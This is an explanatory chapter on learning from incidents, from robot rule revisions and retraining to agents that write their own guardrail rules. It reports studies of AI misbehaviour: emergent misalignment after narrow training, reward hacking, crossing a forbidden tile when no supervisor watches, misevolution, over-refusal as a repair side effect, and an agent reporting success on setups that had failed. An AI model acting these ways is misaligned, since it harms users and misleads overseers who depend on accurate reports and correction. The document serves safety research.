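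### Narrow and broad revisions

When several revisions fit, a common rule is to choose the smallest. Benjamin argues that the designers probably had good reasons for the rules that did not fail, and that they may want the robot to keep behaving similarly in most situations. He adds that a small revision is easier to review. He also warns against revising an assumption after one unusual event, since normal conditions may return and violate the new version, and the specification could then switch back and forth.

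But a short edit can have large effects. Engineers could repair the warehouse robot's braking rule by deleting the words "when travelling forward", but the rule would then apply to every reversing trip. Changing 2.0 m to 3.0 m alters only one digit, but in the invented figures it makes 150 ordinary trips break the rule. The forklift's false assumption also came from changing a single value. Engineers can better measure the size of an edit by counting how many recorded trips the new rule would have changed.

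A narrow revision can also fail to prevent the next incident. If the engineers mark only the locked door as permanently closed, the robot will wait all night at the next door that somebody locks. A weaker assumption holds in more situations, so events are less likely to violate it again. But the engineers can weaken it only as far as the specification remains realizable. If they drop every assumption about doors, they also have to weaken the guarantee or give the robot another route.

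The choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose the hospital's robots meet a closed door 200 times a day, and 2% of those doors take longer than ten minutes to reopen. A broad rule that sends robots home after ten minutes would cause four needless returns a day, or about 120 a month. If staff lock a new door twice a month, the narrow revision would leave two robots stuck each month. The narrow revision might still be better, since 120 late deliveries of bed linen could do more harm than two stuck robots, but perhaps not if a stuck robot blocks a fire exit.

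The engineers can make some fixes broader than others. They could require robots to wait clear of exits at every door, since this has little downside and prevents the worst outcome whichever door is locked next. They could then mark the one door as closed and leave the delivery rule for other doors unchanged until they have more evidence about how often staff lock them.

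## Retraining a learned system on its own failures

The hospital's engineers could change the required gap from 2.0 m to 3.0 m because the number appeared in a rule. Many robots and software agents have no such rule to edit. Instead, they use a neural network that has learned from examples which action to take in each situation, a learned behaviour called a policy. The network contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and each one affects how the network responds to many situations. No single parameter sets the distance to keep from a pedestrian, so engineers have to change the policy indirectly, by changing the examples or rewards and retraining the network.

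### The retraining cycle

Suppose a warehouse robot learned to steer by copying human drivers, and it keeps clipping pallets wrapped in clear plastic. The engineers collect perhaps 40 failures from a month of logs. That is too few, so they search for similar cases, including wrapped pallets that the robot passed safely, and create variations in simulation. Someone then labels each case with the action the robot should have taken. The engineers mix these examples with the old training data, retrain the network, and compare the new version with the old one on both wrapped pallets and ordinary trips.

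Searching for similar cases involves diagnosing the failure. If all 40 collisions happened in the evening, the cause could be the plastic, the low light or the two together, and the engineers will collect different examples depending on which they suspect.

### How small errors compound

Good drivers seldom come within a few centimetres of a pallet, so their recordings contain few examples of how to recover from that position. When a robot trained on these recordings makes a small steering error, it reaches a situation that its training did not cover, where it is more likely to make another error.

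*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from a bound on how much errors can compound. A trip has *T* steps, and ε is the chance that the robot errs at each step in the situations an expert driver meets. In the worst case, the robot never recovers from its first error. Each step then has a chance ε of starting a run of up to *T* errors, so the expected number of errors can be as high as *T*²ε. With trips of 100 steps and one error per 1,000 steps, the bound is 100² × 0.001 = 10 errors a trip. If errors did not compound, the robot would average 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 errors a trip.

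Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing examples by letting the robot make its own mistakes:

1. The expert drives, and the engineers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. That policy drives, and the expert states the right action for every situation it reaches.
3. The engineers add these labelled situations to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
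4. They repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the version that performs best in validation.

With enough rounds, DAgger can find a policy whose extra cost is at most about *uT*ε plus a constant. Here *T* is the length of the trip, ε is the error rate in situations that the learned policies reach, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can recover within a few steps, *u* is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to *T*. If one wrong turn sends the robot off a loading dock, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the guarantee is no better than for plain copying. The proof also assumes a mathematically convenient loss function (a measure of error that training tries to reduce), and deep neural networks generally do not satisfy that assumption.

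Ross and colleagues found that DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart and at playing Super Mario Bros. Crashes in a game are harmless, but on a public road step 2 would mean letting a policy with known faults keep driving, so an operator would need to use simulation or have a person ready to take over.

### What a takeover reveals

When a safety driver takes the wheel, the log records how to recover from a situation the policy got into, which is the kind of example DAgger needs. But unlike DAgger's expert, who labels every step, the safety driver shows the right action only from the takeover onwards.

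Suppose a car starts drifting towards a cyclist. The driver notices after two seconds and takes another second to grab the wheel and swerve. At ten camera frames a second, the log contains 30 frames of drifting before the takeover. If the engineers assume that the driver approved of everything up to that point, they will train the car to drift towards cyclists. If they discard those frames and keep only the swerve, the car may learn to swerve at the last moment instead of staying in its lane.

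Someone can label the 30 frames afterwards, but it is hard to judge from a recording when the error began and what steering angle would have been right. The engineers could instead treat the takeover only as evidence that the preceding actions led to a bad situation, and penalise those actions in training without specifying the right ones. This teaches the system less, but it is safer when the right action is unclear.

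A human takeover also does not show whether the car would have corrected itself, and the person may be wrong. For example, a remote agent gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus in Austin, and training on that answer would have taught Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses.

### Why training can neglect a rare failure

Training reduces the average loss over all the examples, so a rare failure has little influence. Suppose a robot's network is trained on 1,000,000 examples. The ordinary ones have an average loss of 0.1, which under a common definition of loss means the network gives the right action a probability of about 90%. One failure has a loss of 10, which means a probability of only about 1 in 22,000.

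That failure adds 10 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.00001 to the average, so correcting it completely would lower the average from 0.10001 to 0.1. If the correction also made the system do worse by 0.00002 on each ordinary example, the average would rise, so training would tend to leave the failure in place.

A large fleet often encounters situations that are rare for a single robot. If 1,000 robots each choose ten actions a second, a situation that arises once in a million actions occurs about every 100 seconds.

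The engineers could count the failure 10,000 times. Its weighted loss would then be 10,000 × 10 = 100,000, which equals the total for all the ordinary examples. Training would favour any change that removed the failure and less than doubled the ordinary loss. Doubling the ordinary loss would lower the typical probability of the right action on an ordinary trip from about 90% to 82%.

A large network can often avoid most of that penalty by memorising the one example, but then the robot may still clip a pallet it approaches from another angle. Ten thousand varied examples would teach it more than one example counted 10,000 times, although they cost far more to collect and label.

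### Forgetting and negative flips

If engineers retrain a robot only on its failures, it can lose its other skills because nothing in the loss preserves them. Machine learning researchers call this forgetting. Mixing in old data helps, as does penalizing departures from the old version's outputs, but neither method protects every case. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that reducing the average error does not constrain what a model does on any specific example.

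In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) use the term "negative flip" for a regression, meaning a case that an update breaks. The negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the number of cases tested.

Suppose an update reduces the robot's failures on 10,000 test scenarios from 200 to 150:

| | New version succeeds | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
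| Old version succeeded | 9,730 | 70 | 9,800 |
| Old version failed | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Total | 9,850 | 150 | 10,000 |

The update repaired 120 scenarios and broke 70, so the negative flip rate is 70 ÷ 10,000 = 0.7%. An operator that looks only at the totals sees 50 fewer failures and misses the 70 new ones. If the 120 repaired scenarios involved scraped pallets and a few of the 70 new failures involve people, the update has made the warehouse more dangerous.

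Yan and colleagues also compare the rate with the one expected by chance. If the new version's 1.5% of failures fell at random, about 147 of the 9,800 old successes would break. The actual number is 70, about 48% of that, so the two versions fail on the same scenarios more often than chance would explain.

Retraining can cause many negative flips, which are errors on cases the old version got right, even when overall accuracy stays the same. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. Both were right on 78.3% of images, but their results differed on 10.4%. If half of those differences were negative flips, replacing one classifier with the other would introduce errors on 5.2% of images for no gain in accuracy. Engineers cannot find all negative flips by checking cases where the new version is unsure, because the flips typically include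 high-confidence mistakes (*ELODI*, 2022).

To reduce negative flips, Yan and colleagues used focal distillation, which trains the new version to match the old one's outputs, with extra weight on examples the old version got right. On the ImageNet collection of photographs, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. Giving those examples more weight in ordinary training reduced the negative flip rate only to 5.72%. On another collection, iNaturalist, this simpler method raised the rate from 7.77% to 11.07%.

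These experiments used image classifiers, which make one decision per picture. A robot's errors change what it encounters next, so one negative flip early in a trip can lead to several more failures. Engineers therefore need to compare versions over whole simulated trips as well as on single recorded frames.

### When narrow training changes unrelated behaviour

Comparing a retrained model with its predecessor finds regressions only in the behaviour the comparison covers, and training a language model can change behaviour that seems unrelated to the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, while a version trained on secure code did not. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

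The size of the effect depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions the researchers had selected for interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced emergent misalignment by training models on bad advice (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. When asked for ways to make money quickly, GPT-4o trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on correct advice did not become misaligned.

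Reinforcement learning had a similar effect when the grader rewarded incorrect answers, even though a reward is only a score and gives the model no harmful text to copy. A company that trains an agent with a faulty grader could therefore change more than the behaviour it meant to correct.

Later experiments found large effects in some open models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned responses from 0% to 40.7%. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained narrowly on medical, financial or sports data gave misaligned answers to prompts outside those fields 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively.

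Schreiber and Goldstein found that training on insecure code had a consistent side effect in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They trained each model twice with different random seeds, tested it on 240 prompts and compared it with a version trained on secure code. The side effect usually appeared late in training, after the model had largely learned the task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided it while preserving at least 90% of task performance. Engineers making a repair therefore have a reason to save intermediate versions and test them for side effects, instead of testing only the final one.

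Researchers also disagree about how to measure the effect and what causes it. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that reported rates depend on the questions, the grading model and its thresholds. Across eight models and 13 training datasets, they found that models with similar overall rates could behave badly in very different ways. A single score can therefore hide which behaviour a repair has damaged.

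The form of the data also matters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that human-written web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause misalignment, but synthetic questions and answers made from the same content did.

Most of these experiments deliberately trained models on bad examples, while a repair normally uses corrected ones. Domingues and colleagues found almost no effect when they trained models on the same prompts with good answers. The risk is greater when labels or rewards are wrong, or when engineers train on records of failures without correcting them.

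Reversing the damage may also be harder than it first appeared. Wang and colleagues suppressed the misalignment from insecure code with about 200 harmless examples. Rao, Gong and colleagues (*An Emergent Mirage*, 2026) found in their own experiments that such rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for response length. A model can seem to recover because the length of its answers has changed.

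### Automated repair of ten known failures

Narrow training can also repair a specific problem without obvious damage elsewhere. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to retrain small open models. The agents worked on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), hallucination and obeying malicious instructions hidden in data.

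For each failure, five agents spent up to 48 hours reading earlier research, proposing training methods and sharing their results. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the retrained model on three to five public benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions or an additional benchmark that the researchers held back.

The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the held-back benchmark for all ten failures. The selected methods also reduced bad behaviour in nearly all the longer simulated conversations and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed proposals from 28 experienced human researchers, although only the agents could revise their ideas after seeing results.

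In the main experiments, the researchers tested for side effects on general knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following. They rejected a method if its score on any test was below the original model's and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. With 200 or 300 questions per test, the intervals were wide enough that a model could lose roughly 11 to 13 percentage points and still pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten selected methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that capability is unchanged. It also compares only average scores, so it would miss negative flips that new successes offset.

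Repairing one failure could also make another worse, so in two further experiments on larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, the researchers scored ten safety problems together. They rejected any version of a model that became significantly worse on any of the ten, produced more incoherent text, refused more harmless requests or showed more awareness of being tested.

Refusing harmless requests was by far the most common side effect, contributing to 69 of the 73 rejections in the 32-billion-parameter experiment. On nine of the ten problems, the highest-scoring rejected version closed more of the safety gap than the best accepted version, partly by refusing more requests. Without the check for side effects, the search would have selected a version that looked much safer but was less useful.

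The number of benchmarks also mattered. When the agents optimised just one test of resistance to hidden instructions, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that test. On two other tests of the same failure, it closed the gap by 2% on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. Similarly, an operator that retrains a model against a single incident could end up with one that passes a replay of the incident but still fails in a slightly different situation.

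These results are consistent with the work on emergent misalignment, because Chen and colleagues used data meant to improve behaviour and discarded methods with large measured side effects. They also chose failures that researchers already knew how to measure, whereas an operator may have no way to measure a new kind of failure after an incident. Claude models served as the agents, the monitors that checked for cheating, and the auditor and judge in the simulated conversations, so those checks may miss some of the same problems.

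### Releasing only a probable improvement

A new policy can score higher on average than the old one in a limited test by luck. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, propose a stricter rule than comparing average scores. The operator chooses a minimum average score, such as the old policy's, and an acceptable chance of error, δ, such as 5%. The program releases a new policy only if the lower confidence limit on its average score is at least that minimum. Otherwise, it returns "no solution found" and the old policy stays in service.

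The program can use logs from the old policy to test a new one before anyone runs it. It uses one-fifth of the logged trips to search for a candidate and keeps the rest for the safety test. It tests only one candidate, because testing two on the same trips could double the chance of wrongly approving one.

Since the old policy produced the logs, the program has to reweight them. Suppose the old policy slowed down at a junction with probability 0.2 and the new one would with probability 0.6. A trip in which the robot slowed down gets a weight of 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3, and a trip in which it didn't gets a weight of 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. If a trip includes several decisions, the program multiplies their ratios. It then calculates the lower limit from the weighted scores.

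In a simulated task where a car has to climb a hill, the most cautious version of the method produced a safe improvement from 900 trips. Versions with looser statistical assumptions needed fewer, sometimes as few as 50. With δ set at 5%, the program wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6% of the time in that task and never in the other two tasks.

The risk accumulates with each update an operator releases. The original paper put the chance of at least one bad release at no more than 2δ over any number of rounds, but Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this to *k*δ for *k* rounds. If δ is 5%, the bound after ten rounds is 50%. To keep the total risk over ten rounds to at most 5%, an operator has to set δ at 0.5%, which requires more data for each update.

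The guarantee also holds only if conditions stay the same after the release, so a new warehouse layout can invalidate it. The scores need known upper and lower limits, and the log has to include the probability with which the old policy chose each action. If the old policy never slowed at the junction, the log contains no evidence about what happens when a robot slows there.

The guarantee covers only the average score, so it can miss an increase in rare harms. Suppose each trip scores between 0 and 1, and a crash scores 0. A new policy raises the average score of trips without a crash from 0.80 to 0.81 but increases the crash rate from one in a million trips to one in 10,000. The additional crashes lower the average by only about 0.00008, so the program can correctly confirm an improvement even though crashes have become 100 times as common.

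The engineers can give crashes a much larger penalty, but they then need far more data, because the program rescales every score to lie between 0 and 1. If the penalty for a crash is a million points, an average gain of one point per trip becomes a gain of about one-millionth. With δ at 5%, one term alone in the most cautious bound requires about 8.6 million test trips to confirm a gain that small.

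The versions that need less data are less reliable when failures are rare. If the old policy crashes once in a million trips, a log of 100,000 trips has about a 90% chance of containing no crashes. One of these versions estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the logged trips, so it cannot account for crashes missing from the log. The method is therefore better suited to frequent, minor failures, such as unnecessary braking, than to rare collisions.

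## Software agents that write rules from their own incidents

Companies that build software agents often use another company's language model and cannot retrain it. Their agents can still learn from failures, because a model's behaviour depends on the text it reads as well as on its parameters. After a failure, the agent writes a rule, note or procedure, which the program running the agent saves and adds to the model's instructions on later runs. The model stays the same and retains nothing between runs, so an engineer can remove the lesson by deleting the text.

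The approach goes back to Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023. An agent that fails a task writes an account of what went wrong and uses it when it retries the task. Reflexion relies on detailed feedback, such as error messages or software test results. Safety incidents are harder to learn from because the agent may get no explanation of what it did wrong and may next meet the hazard in a different task.

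### From a copied file to a guardrail rule

*AIR* (Agent Incident Response), by Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), gives an agent a procedure for handling its own incidents. In the paper's example, a user asks a coding agent to tidy a project directory and report on the system's configuration. The request is harmless and the agent's plan looks reasonable, but the agent copies a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder inside the project, which exposes the file's contents.

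AIR responds in four steps:

1. Detection: after the agent runs code, it checks a rule that developers wrote in advance, which asks whether "a sensitive file has been copied into an unprotected directory". The agent inspects the folder and its own recent actions to answer.
2. Containment: the agent deletes the copy.
3. Recovery: the agent confirms that no other sensitive files are exposed, and AIR ends the original task.
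4. Prevention: the agent writes a guardrail rule, which is a check on planned actions that can block them. This one blocks any plan that "suggests copying files from system directories into user-level folders".

The detection rule applies to what has already happened, while the guardrail rule applies to what the agent intends to do, so it can stop the next copy. The two rules also cover different cases. The guardrail rule would also block a copy of a harmless system file, but it would miss a sensitive file stored elsewhere, or an agent that reads the system file and pastes its contents into the report.

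Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on three agents built on GPT-5. One writes and runs code, one handles objects in a simulated home, and one uses a web browser. The tasks came from benchmarks designed to lead agents into harmful actions. The researchers wrote the detection rules themselves, using the benchmarks' own descriptions of each risk, and judged by hand whether an incident had occurred and whether the response had worked. Adding up their results by category gives these totals:

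| Agent | Risky tasks | Incidents | Detected | Contained and repaired | Same incident prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 750 | 567 | 542 (96%) | 122 of 122 that were reversible | 535 (94%) |
| Household | 250 | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 138 (97%) |
| Browser | 210 | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 43 (91%) |

The totals support the abstract's claim that all success rates exceed 90%, but not the introduction's claim of more than 95% for repair and prevention. Most of the coding agent's incidents, such as deleting a file or posting it online, were irreversible, so for those AIR could only try to prevent the next one.

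Much of this success depended on people describing the incidents and repairs in advance. When the researchers removed the repair instructions in a separate comparison and let the agents work out the repairs themselves, the repair success rate fell from 92% to 81% for the household agent and from 98% to 77% for the browser agent.

Xiao and colleagues also had GPT-5 write the detection rules. These rules caught between 85% and 96% of incidents, depending on the agent, but some were too narrow or too broad. A rule against putting a metal fork in the microwave could miss other dangerous objects. A rule that a "microwave may cause a fire hazard" identified no specific danger and made false alarms more likely. Other rules called for impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file. They recommend that people check and correct rules written by a model. Their examples concern detection rules,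 but an agent that writes a guardrail rule after one incident has the same difficulty deciding how far to generalise.

On average, AIR took 7 to 12 seconds to confirm an incident, 11 to 26 seconds to contain and repair it, and 36 to 94 seconds to write the guardrail rule. These delays matter little when incidents are rare, but the checks also slow ordinary work. Safe tasks took 44% longer for the household agent and 40% longer for the browser agent.

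### What preventing the same incident tests

Xiao and colleagues count a guardrail rule as successful if it prevents the same incident in future runs. This criterion does not test whether the agent could cause the same harm in another way, or whether the rule also blocks harmless work.

An experiment in the paper's appendix looks at recurrence over three rounds. The agents started with no guardrail rules and could add or refine them after each incident:

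| Agent | Tasks per round | Incidents in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Household | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Browser | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The coding agent prevented 54 incidents with only nine rules, so a typical rule covered several tasks, which is better than memorising each incident. But the agents repeated the same tasks in every round, so the experiment does not show how the rules perform on new ones. Every task was risky, so a rule blocking every plan would also have reduced incidents to zero.

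In tests, AIR raised no false alarms on 50 safe household tasks and 35 safe browser tasks. The household test was fairly demanding because the safe tasks resembled the risky ones, such as putting a potato in the microwave where the risky version used a fork. Even so, no false alarms in 50 tasks is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

The browser result is weaker because the agent completed only eight of the 35 tasks. It failed the rest because it could not handle the websites, and an agent that gets stuck early may never reach the step that would trigger a false alarm. The paper reports no such test for the coding agent. It also counts only tasks that AIR wrongly flagged as incidents and gives no separate figure for harmless plans that the agents' own guardrail rules blocked.

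### Learning from a one-bit warning

AIR needs someone to describe each kind of incident beforehand. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) tested whether an agent could work out the rule itself from a bare warning. He calls the method EPO-Safe.

Each of his tasks has two scores, a visible reward that the agent sees and a hidden performance score that it never sees. The hidden score measures what the designer wants. After each step, the agent receives one bit of information about safety: a warning that the action was dangerous, or no warning. The warning does not include a reason.

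In one puzzle, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The designer wants the agent to avoid pushing the box down into a corner, because that can't be undone. The direct route does this, and earns a visible reward of 45 but a hidden performance score of 35. A slightly longer route pushes the box sideways and scores 43 on both. After one round of attempts, the agent wrote that entering the box's cell from the north was dangerous and entering it from the west was safe.

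The agent began with the instruction "Navigate to the target efficiently." In each of three rounds, it made three attempts at a puzzle, reviewed its plans, rewards and warnings, and rewrote the instruction as a list of up to ten rules. Gallego ran the whole procedure three times each with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on five grid puzzles. He also wrote five text versions, including a database migration and a queue of support tickets, with five attempts per round.

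In the text tasks, both models finished with no warnings, and their hidden performance equaled their visible reward. Results on the grid puzzles were less consistent. In the "absent supervisor" puzzle, a shortcut crosses a forbidden tile. Hidden performance always includes a penalty for crossing it, but the visible reward does so only when a supervisor is present. The safe route scores 41 on both measures.

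Gallego writes that the agent reached a hidden performance of 41 with both models. His results table supports this for Gemini, but lists a median of 25 for Claude, whose three runs scored 17, 25 and 41.

The same table shows a median of zero warnings for Claude, but the agent may still have crossed the tile. The program warns only when the hidden performance is lower than the visible reward. When the supervisor is present, both scores include the penalty, so the agent can cross the tile without a warning.

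### When reflection makes the agent worse

Gallego also tested agents that reflected on the visible reward alone. In the boat-race puzzle, the designer wants the agent to go clockwise around a track, and Claude did so from the start. It then rewrote its instructions after each round:

| Round | Visible reward | Hidden performance | Dangerous steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
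| 3 | −5 | −10 | 45 |

Two rounds of reflection turned a safe policy into an unsafe one, and two of Claude's three runs ended this way. The visible reward fell as well, so the agent had replaced a good instruction with one that was worse by either measure. This does not fit Gallego's interpretation of the result as reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what the designer wants.

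The agent also read "No safety warnings" after every attempt, even if some of its steps had been dangerous. The experiment therefore compares accurate warnings with false reassurance, not with a lack of safety information.

Reflecting on reward alone did not always make agents less safe. In another puzzle, an item gives the agent a bonus but randomises most of its later actions. Both models learned to avoid the item because taking it usually lowered their total reward. An agent can learn from reward alone to avoid a dangerous action if that action also lowers its score. In the support-ticket task, the dangerous action does not lower the score, because closing a ticket earns three visible points while resolving it earns one. Gemini closed every ticket when it reflected on reward alone, but it also did so without any reflection.

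Warnings in real systems are sometimes wrong, so Gallego added false ones to Claude's safe steps in the grid puzzles. When half of the safe steps produced a false warning, hidden performance fell by an average of 15%. It fell from 43 to 35 in the box puzzle and from 41 to 17 in the absent-supervisor puzzle. The lower scores match those of the unsafe routes, so false warnings removed the whole benefit of learning in both puzzles. Two other puzzles were unaffected.

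The model did badly in the boat race when only 5% of safe steps produced a false warning, but its performance recovered when false warnings were more frequent. Gallego suggests that the model acted on occasional false warnings but disregarded frequent ones as unreliable. He did not test missed warnings, which he expects to cause more trouble than false ones.

### Procedures for repairing cloud software

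*A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that keeps web applications running. Its incidents are faults in the application rather than harms the agent caused, but it also has to turn a single event into a reusable lesson.

After resolving an incident, the agent writes a playbook and a detector. The playbook explains how to confirm the cause and repair it, and can include scripts. It uses placeholders instead of service names, so the agent can apply it elsewhere. The detector is a short program that looks for signs of the fault and points to the playbook. For example, if one service failed because its settings file was missing, the detector looks for any service missing one. Detectors run without a language model, so constant monitoring takes little compute.

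The operator accepts a new detector if its code compiles and the playbooks it names exist. These checks do not show that the detector would have caught the original fault, that it avoids false alarms when the application is healthy, or that the playbook will work on another service. The agent has some evidence that the original repair worked, because it has to keep working on the fault until the application's health checks pass. But it generalises the repair afterwards, and the general version gets no real test until the next incident.

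The operator can correct some mistakes later. It logs which detectors fired and which playbooks the agent used, and the agent consults the log when revising the detectors and playbooks. For example, the agent can narrow a detector that keeps firing without cause.

Li and colleagues compared four kinds of memory on the same sequence of 200 artificial incidents in four applications. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6:

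| What the agent could consult | Incidents correctly diagnosed and repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier incidents | 62.7% |
| Full records, retrieved by similarity of wording | 59.4% |
| Full records, chosen by the model | 31.8% |
| Playbooks and detectors | 65.4% |

Access to full records made the agent less successful. When it chose the records itself, it tended to focus on one it found early that looked relevant, and to keep pursuing the explanation that record suggested after the evidence supported a different one. Operators therefore cannot assume that an agent will learn from old incident reports just because it has access to them.

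Playbooks and detectors mainly saved time. The researchers froze the agent's memory after 50 incidents and tested it on 30 new ones that repeated known faults with different details. The median time to resolve an incident fell from 584 seconds to 282. The agent solved 18 of the 30, one fewer than an agent without memory. On 30 incidents with unfamiliar faults, both agents solved 17. Detectors suggested irrelevant playbooks in nine of the 30, and the agent rejected them.

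Evidence of learning like this is rare in the field. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, examined 22 systems that use language models to run online services and found that none had been evaluated for learning. Several reused old incident records, but no study showed that a fault took fewer resources to resolve when it recurred. The survey's search ended in August 2026, and its audit does not include the Self-Defining Operator.

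Li and colleagues' experiment provides that comparison, at least for speed. But they injected the faults themselves, and Zhao and colleagues warn that such benchmarks do not establish how a system handles failures that arise naturally.

### Losing safety through experience

An agent can become less safe even as it becomes more capable through experience. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) calls this "misevolution" and reports it in agents that update their model, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps they follow). Even agents built on leading models had problems, which included weaker safety behaviour, insecure tools that agents created and reused, and reward hacking after deployment. Instructions to prevent misevolution helped somewhat but were far from a full solution.

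An agent's memory can make it less safe even when no single entry looks dangerous. Suppose an office agent skips a confirmation step, finishes sooner and receives a good rating. It notes that users prefer quick completion. After 50 similar notes, it may skip the confirmation before deleting a customer's files. Each note is an accurate record of a satisfied user, so an engineer who reviews them one at a time might approve them all.

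The risk also depends on what the saved text can do. AIR's guardrail rules can only block actions, so a bad rule can make the agent less useful or stop it from doing something urgent. A playbook tells the agent to act, sometimes with a script that changes a live system, so a mistake in it can cause the same damage on every service where the agent applies it. Operators therefore have more reason to test playbooks than guardrail rules before accepting them.

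### Readable rules and their limits

Written rules are easier to inspect and reverse than changes made by retraining. One of Gallego's agents saved an exact eight-step route through a puzzle, and a reviewer can see that the route will fail if the layout changes. If a retrained network had memorised the same route, a reviewer might not be able to find it in the parameters. Li and colleagues keep their agent's playbooks and detectors under version control, so engineers can see and undo each change.

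However, someone has to notice the problem before they can undo it. An agent also may not follow a rule even if the rule is readable, as OpenAI's tests of its models against the Model Spec showed. Deleting a rule, like rolling back an agent, does not undo what the agent has already done.

Rules become harder to manage as they accumulate. Suppose each guardrail rule wrongly blocks one harmless task in 200, independently of the others, a rate that would look acceptable if an engineer tested the rule alone. With 11 rules, the number AIR's household agent ended with, the agent would wrongly block about 5% of harmless tasks. With 100 rules, it would block about 39%.

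Zhao and colleagues recommend storing expiry information with saved procedures, because a repair that once worked can become unsafe after the system changes. Deleting old rules is also risky. Li and colleagues keep playbooks that the agent seldom uses, because a fault that appears once a year may be the hardest to work out again. They mark a playbook for review when a software update removes or renames something it mentions. That is probably a better trigger than age or disuse, although it will miss changes that don't affect names.

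Rules can also conflict. After one incident an agent might write "never delete a file without asking", and after another "delete all copies of customer data when the task ends". If nobody is available to ask when the task ends, it cannot follow both. Engineers can check formal rules for such conflicts before deployment, but when rules are written in ordinary sentences, the model usually has to resolve the conflict during the task. Rules that only block actions can also leave the agent no permitted way to finish, which Bouke found in several agent incidents.

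An agent that judges its own incident may repeat the misunderstanding that caused it. If the agent did not recognise a file as sensitive when copying it, it may not do so afterwards either. AIR reduces this risk by having the agent answer a specific question that a person wrote. Xiao and colleagues also suggest passing uncertain cases to a person, but this would not help when the agent is confident and wrong.

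Li and colleagues measured the effect of self-judgment in a different task, setting up 11 applications from their source code. When the agent decided whether it had finished, it reported success every time, but only four applications passed an external test. Some of the others lacked required databases. The researchers then added a separate judge, which wrote health checks based on a person's definition of a healthy application. All 11 passed, but the average time rose from 46 minutes to 107. The judge used the same model as the agent, so a company may be able to get much of the benefit of an independent check without buying a second model.

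## Testing whether a revision worked

After revising a system in response to an incident, engineers need evidence that does not depend on their confidence in the repair, just as Li and colleagues' agent needed a separate judge. They usually start with tests in which a mistake harms nobody, then monitor the incident rate in service.

### Replaying the incident

Engineers first feed the inputs recorded during the incident to the revised software. If the warehouse robot still brakes too late, the repair has failed. If it brakes in time, they learn less, because they wrote the revision using that recording.

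A replay is also reliable only until the revised system acts differently from the log. Suppose a recorded car was travelling at a steady 10 m/s and the revised version brakes at 5 m/s². After one second it would be 2.5 m behind the recorded car's position, and after two seconds it would have stopped 10 m behind. The software still receives images recorded from farther along the road, so its later decisions are poor evidence of how it would actually drive.

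In a replay of the school bus fault, the revised Waymo car should stay still at the moment when the recorded car set off. The replay can confirm that decision, but a car that never moved again would also pass. The replay cannot show whether the revised car would leave at the right time, because the rest of the recording comes from a car driving past the bus.

Agents built on language models need many replays. If an agent used to fail half the time, ten clean replays in a row are good evidence that the revision helped somewhat, but they are still compatible with a failure rate of about one in four.

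### Variations and earlier cases

In a simulator, other road users can react to the revised car, so engineers can see what happens after its first new decision. They can also vary the details of the incident, such as how far away the bus is or whether a van hides the stop arm. A repair that fits only the recorded case will probably fail some of these variations.

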